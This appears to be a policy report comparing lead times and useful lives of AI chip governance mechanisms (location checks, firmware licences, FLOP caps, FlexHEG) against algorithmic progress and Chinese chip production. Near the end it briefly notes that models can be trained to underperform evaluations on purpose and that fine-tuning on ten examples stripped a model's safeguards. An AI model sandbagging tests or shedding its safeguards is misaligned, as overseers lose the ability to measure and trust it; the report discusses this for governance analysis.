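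Even if Huawei stays four years behind Nvidia, China would have far more compute in 2030 than it has today. Huawei would produce about as much compute that year as Nvidia did in 2026. On Somala and Bye's figures, that is the equivalent of roughly 19 million H100s, nearly as much as all the AI compute in the world at the end of 2025. The United States could still have a large lead, but it could not put a licence or a location check on Huawei's chips without China's agreement.

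## Which mechanisms can arrive in time, and what would help?

If Ansari's scenarios are right, governments can require new features in nearly all advanced chips for roughly another five to nine years. Better algorithms leave some mechanisms much less time. Location checks, basic firmware licences and compute accounts could all be in use within about two years, and none of them fails just because training gets cheaper. A cap on training FLOP would probably arrive too late if it needed new chips.

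### Lead time and useful life side by side

| Mechanism | Lead time | What it depends on | Useful life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export limits on chip specifications | Days, once officials have agreed on a rule | The limits cover whatever makes a chip useful for AI | One to five months before Nvidia had a redesigned chip, in three past cases |
| Location checks | 6–12 months to build; about three years to reach 85% of foreign compute under the Chip Security Act | The US still wants to keep chips out of China, and owners can't fake the replies | Until about 2030 or later, on current forecasts of Chinese chip making |
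| Firmware licences | About six months to build, plus time for owners to install them | Dangerous work needs licensed chips, and owners can't break the firmware | Until someone breaks the firmware, perhaps within months |
| Compute accounting | One to two years | Auditors can find all of a company's chips, and AI research needs many of them | No fixed end |
| On-chip FLOP caps | 3.5–6 years | Training compute is a good guide to capability | 1.7–4.2 years, with a 100-fold margin |
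| FlexHEG | 3–8 years for tamper-evident retrofits; 6–12 for tamper-proof chips | Engineers can write rules that pick out dangerous work, and cooperating countries make the chips | Until other countries make enough chips of their own; each set of rules may last only months |

Location checks are the best option because the United States can introduce them well before China is likely to catch up in chip making. Export limits can be introduced soonest, but they are also the controls Nvidia has adapted to most quickly. They can still be worth having, since a redesigned chip such as the H20 may be far worse for training than the original. FlexHEG hardware could stay useful for years because its rules can change. On the slower schedules, though, governments may have lost the power to require it by the time it is ready.

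### Can a FLOP cap outrun better algorithms?

Suppose that new chips refuse to train any model with more than 10^24 FLOP, and that a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today. The cap has a safety margin of 100. If the compute needed for the capability falls by a factor of *a* every year, then:

Useful life = ln 100 / ln *a*

CNAS estimates that development would take 1.5 to 4 years. Adding about two years for new chips to spread gives a lead time of 3.5 to 6 years. The table subtracts this lead time from the useful life, so a negative number means the cap arrives too late.

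| Yearly fall in compute needed | Useful life | Years of use on the fastest schedule | Years of use on the slowest schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 0.7 | −1.8 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | −0.9 | −3.4 |
| 16-fold | 1.7 years | −1.8 | −4.3 |

The cap is useful in only one of the six cases, and then for about eight months. Even that assumes that every new chip has the cap as soon as development ends, and that covering 85% of world compute is enough, which would take two years at current growth. With the four years of spread that Ansari uses, the cap isn't useful in any of the six cases.

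Shortening the lead time helps more reliably than widening the margin. A year saved in development adds a year of use at any rate of progress. Making the margin ten times as wide adds 2.1 years if progress is threefold a year, but only ten months if it is 16-fold.

The rate of progress could also change. If it were sixfold in the first year and 16-fold a year after that, the 100-fold margin would last 2.0 years instead of 2.6.

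A government that relies on monitoring large clusters also faces the problem that the chips it misses get faster. If the speed of the largest hidden cluster grows by a factor of *h* every year, the useful life becomes ln 100 / (ln *a* + ln *h*). If the owner keeps the same number of chips but replaces them with newer ones, *h* is about 1.6, the yearly growth in performance per chip. At sixfold progress, the useful life would then be about two years.

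All these figures are less precise than they look, because the 10^26 FLOP in the example is a guess. If the true figure were a tenth of that, the margin would run out 1.3 years earlier at sixfold progress per year.

The calculation is also too simple because it treats a late cap as useless, when a government could set the cap lower to make up for the delay. After 3.5 years of sixfold annual progress, training a model with the same capability would take about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. But a cap 100 times lower than that would block any training job that takes a single H100 more than about two and a half months, and many university researchers run jobs of that size.

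### Rules that can change after sale

FlexHEG is meant to keep controls on chips from going out of date by making their rules replaceable. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that each chip might have to install an update every three months or stop working, and that the authorities could shorten or lengthen this interval. If developers moved most of their training compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, the authorities could within months change what the chips count. If the rules were fixed in hardware, they would have to wait for another generation of chips.

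Updating a mechanism's rules extends its useful life only if someone can write a better rule. The designers give the example of a model that looks for flaws in a computer system. The chip does the same work whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them, so no update could separate the two uses. The designers also expect that keeping the rules up to date with AI methods may be slow and expensive, although AI programming tools could reduce the cost.

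Some parts of a chip can't be updated. Ansari relays a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, that if an encryption method built into the hardware becomes unsafe, owners have to replace the hardware. Petrie's off-switch design has this weakness because it fixes the public keys permanently in the chip. Ansari lists quantum computers as a long-term threat to such designs.

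### Who would control the updates?

Buyers of an updatable chip would have to accept rules written after they bought it. A government that controlled the updates could use them to slow down a type of chip or model used mainly by its rivals. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, would therefore give each of a small group of major states a veto over new rules. The veto protects against abuse but makes the rules harder to tighten, since the member least worried about AI risks decides how strict they can be. A larger group would also take longer to agree, using up some of the time that updates are supposed to save.

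Updates that expire have the same weakness as expiring licences, since a state could stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign the next update. This would be worst if that state had secretly found a way to free its own chips from the rules. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority of the group extend the old rules while negotiations continue.

That solution also has a loophole, because some members could publicly agree to stricter rules and then secretly sign an extension of the old ones for their own data centres. Inspectors could require proof of which version each chip runs, but a government might claim that any chips it withheld were lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also propose keeping each state's signing key in a secure device that numbers its signatures and will not sign conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

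A "ratchet" would allow rules to become looser but never stricter. Owners could buy chips without fearing new demands, but regulators would have to start with very strict rules and couldn't force anyone to fix a security flaw. A ratchet might suit the period just after a serious AI accident, if governments wanted to stop most large training runs and then permit them again step by step. It would be a poor fit for governments that want to start with light rules and tighten them as they learn more.

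Chips that can only prove what they did give governments much less power to abuse than chips that can also block uses. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on proof alone would probably be more stable too. If one side caught the other cheating, it could drop its own limits at once. If the chips enforced the rules, the honest side might be stuck with restricted chips while the cheater built up a lead. This seems a strong reason to begin with verification, at least between countries that can retaliate. Verification would not restrain a terrorist group, which has no reason to prove what its chips did.

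### Installing features early and securing them in stages

CNAS proposes installing security features now and switching them on later, so that most of the lead time passes before the controls are needed. Once the features were widespread, a government would only need to agree on a rule and send out an update. However, millions of chips would carry extra hardware that they may never need. Attackers would also have years to study a dormant feature, and foreign buyers couldn't be sure that it would stay dormant.

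A small set of active rules might cause less alarm than a hidden power to add any rule. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes three to start with:

- chips keep a signed record of training runs above some amount of compute
- the most capable models run only on approved installations, so that nobody can copy them freely
- chips check in from time to time, and lose some of their abilities if they don't

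The paper warns that too many rules at the start would push users towards ungoverned chips. It also says that getting chip companies to take part is a bigger obstacle than the engineering.

CNAS's plan to strengthen security in stages would make each version useful while engineers worked on the next, but officials might rely too much on an early version. CNAS recommends a public prize for anyone who can break the security features on today's chips, to find weaknesses before smugglers do. It also recommends expanding sales to riskier places only as the features hold up in safer ones.

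The Chip Security Act also has two stages, but the second is slow. Rehman points out that under the House committee's version, the Commerce Department has two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. If the bill became law in December 2026, the requirement might not start until December 2030. By then, the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen about 1,300-fold if it fell sixfold each year. The original bill gave the department one year for the assessment and obliged it to require any mechanism it found appropriate, whereas the committee's version only allows it to.

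### Thresholds that move with the frontier

Aarne and Petrie think a threshold that rises with the largest training runs is probably enough for an international agreement, because developers with the most compute can use their lead to build defences. They would have countries renegotiate the limits regularly. Countries could allow larger unprotected clusters if inspectors were monitoring them well, and tighten the limit if not.

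If a compute threshold is lowered as one dangerous capability takes less compute to reach, it soon covers ordinary work. A threshold that started at 10^25 FLOP and fell sixfold a year would reach about 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP after three years, which five H100s could perform in a year. Ansari cites a warning that lowering thresholds far enough to catch small but dangerous models would disrupt a lot of harmless academic and business work.

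If legislators wrote a yearly reduction into the law, they would have to guess the rate in advance. A sensible law would include a floor, below which the government would rely on other protections.

### Paying for security with market access

Chip companies have little reason to spend years on features their customers don't want. To change that, CNAS borrows an idea from vaccine policy, the advance market commitment, in which a government guarantees a market for a product before anyone has developed it. In CNAS's version, the Commerce Department would promise chip companies better access to export markets if they built specified security features. This would require no public money, because the companies' reward would be sales that export controls would otherwise prevent.

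Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes a more detailed scheme. At the time, a company in many countries could import up to 1,700 H100s a year, worth about $42.5 million, without an export licence. Burga would cut this limit to 200 in countries where smuggling is likely, but keep the higher limit for chips with a "high security" certificate. Chips could qualify through location checks after 60 days, or through limits on their use after ten months, and would have to resist tampering or reveal it. The chip company would have to show that its design worked, because BIS has too few staff to test every design.

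The export exception was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS has abandoned. BIS could apply the same principle to the licences it now requires for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, for example by approving certified chips faster.

Burga prefers incentives to a blanket requirement because a requirement could force companies to add mechanisms that aren't ready. Location checks are an exception, since existing chips can already support them. A 2016 BIS rule offers a precedent for incentives. It exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if the owner encrypted it well enough, and all the major American cloud companies now offer storage that meets the standard. But encryption was already mature in 2016, while tamper-proof enclosures for AI chips still aren't. Ten months is a reasonable target for firmware limits but not for hardware that must resist a skilled attacker.

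CNAS suggests the reward could include easier sales to lower-risk Chinese customers, while Burga would exclude China because a determined government might break the protections. Excluding China is safer for any mechanism available today, though it makes the reward smaller.

Companies also have to believe the promise. A firm that starts designing a chip in 2027 may not sell it until 2030, and the US government reversed its H20 restriction in three months. A commitment written into law would be more believable than one BIS could withdraw. FlexHEG's designers suggest also creating demand by including tamper protection in the security standards for government data centres and in the government's own chip purchases.

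### Preparing for an agreement before there is one

An agreement between rivals would need a list of existing chips, which governments can start compiling without negotiating. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chip makers' sales records, after which owners could send some chips back for retrofitting. Aarne and Petrie would include even fairly weak chips, because a register is cheap and makes it much easier to extend oversight later. The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman would make this record compulsory, partly because treaty inspectors could use it. Requiring it would cost little compared with searching for the chips later.

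Rivals would also need to trust the chips themselves, which means checking how factories make them. Aarne and Petrie suggest closely examining one in every 1,000 finished devices. If someone had altered 1,000 devices, the chance of picking at least one would be 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. With 5,000 altered devices, it would be over 99%. Such sampling would be a good defence against a large secret training project, which needs thousands of chips, but it would do little to prevent the theft of a model, which may require only one altered device.

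Two countries that couldn't agree on a single trusted design could each build a guarantee processor and put both in every device. The device would lock if the processors gave different results. In Aarne and Petrie's illustration, using two processors raises the overhead from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's price. Both countries would still need to trust the enclosure around the processors. Designing it together could take years, so it makes sense to start before a treaty depends on it.

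Having the hardware ready might also make an agreement more likely. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* gives a 15% chance that the United States and China will sign an AI treaty involving such hardware by 2030, and about 30% if tamper-evident versions are available by 2029. The author says both estimates rest largely on intuition. Part of the difference may arise because governments worried enough to pay for the hardware would be more willing to sign anyway.

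### When would the mechanisms be needed, and when would they be ready?

| Forecast | Date |
|---|---|
| **Need** | |
| A 100-fold margin runs out, at 16-fold to threefold progress | Mid-2028 to early 2031 |
| AI completes month-long software tasks half the time (Whitfill and colleagues) | 2029, or 2033 if growth in compute slows |
| **Readiness** | |
| Location checks on new exports, if the Chip Security Act passes in December 2026 | By December 2027 |
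| Verification tools for a US–China agreement, if work starts in January 2027 (AI Futures Project) | January 2028 to January 2029 |
| Tamper-evident retrofits (*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*) | 2030–2034 |
| Tamper-proof chips in major data centres (the same essay) | 2033–2038 |
| **Closing of the window for requiring chip features** (Ansari) | 2032–2036 |

Some people think the mechanisms will be needed before any of these dates. Dean and Larsen's cap on research compute would start in January 2027, and Rehman doubts that December 2027 is soon enough even for basic location checks. Whitfill and colleagues made their forecast in 2025, before METR found signs that AI was speeding up AI research.

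The readiness dates for hardware are also optimistic, because they show when it could be ready if governments and chip companies made a serious effort. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* estimates a chance of about 50% that tamper-evident or tamper-proof AI hardware will be on sale before 2030, but only 15% if governments do nothing to encourage it.

Tamper-evident retrofits could therefore arrive in time only if the work goes well and AI progress is towards the slow end of the forecasts. Tamper-proof chips would arrive after almost every date by which they might be needed, and perhaps after it is no longer possible to require them.

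### Start on hardware now, or put the effort elsewhere?

FlexHEG's designers accept that the technology may be unnecessary or arrive too late, but think the research is worth funding. Better physical security would help protect model weights from theft. A less secure version could still support domestic rules, and even a few prototypes would let one country test another's model without seeing how it works. Spending on it so far is tiny compared with the cost of a single large AI data centre.

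If progress is sixfold per year, a one-year delay cuts the safety margin by a factor of six and adds another year's output of chips without the feature.

The case for evaluations is that testers can start now and measure dangerous abilities directly, without guessing how much compute those abilities take. But the FlexHEG designers note that nobody has a reliable way to test a model whose developer has trained it to do badly on purpose. A model can also become more dangerous after it passes. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safeguards by training it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. An on-chip meter designed to detect only large training runs would also miss a job that small.

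Societal resilience means making harmful uses of AI less damaging, for example by screening DNA orders or fixing software flaws. It works no matter where an attacker got the model or how little compute it took, so it is the only one of these approaches that doesn't get harder as capabilities spread. But it can't show a rival government that a country is keeping to a limit on training, and each kind of threat needs its own defences.

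A chip register, location checks and compute accounts are cheap enough that they would take little away from evaluations or resilience, and evaluators could use the same records to decide which companies to examine. Tamper-proof chips are expensive, would take many years of scarce engineering work and may not succeed. Governments that expect dangerous capabilities before 2030 would do better to spend most of the money for such chips on defences and tamper-evident retrofits.
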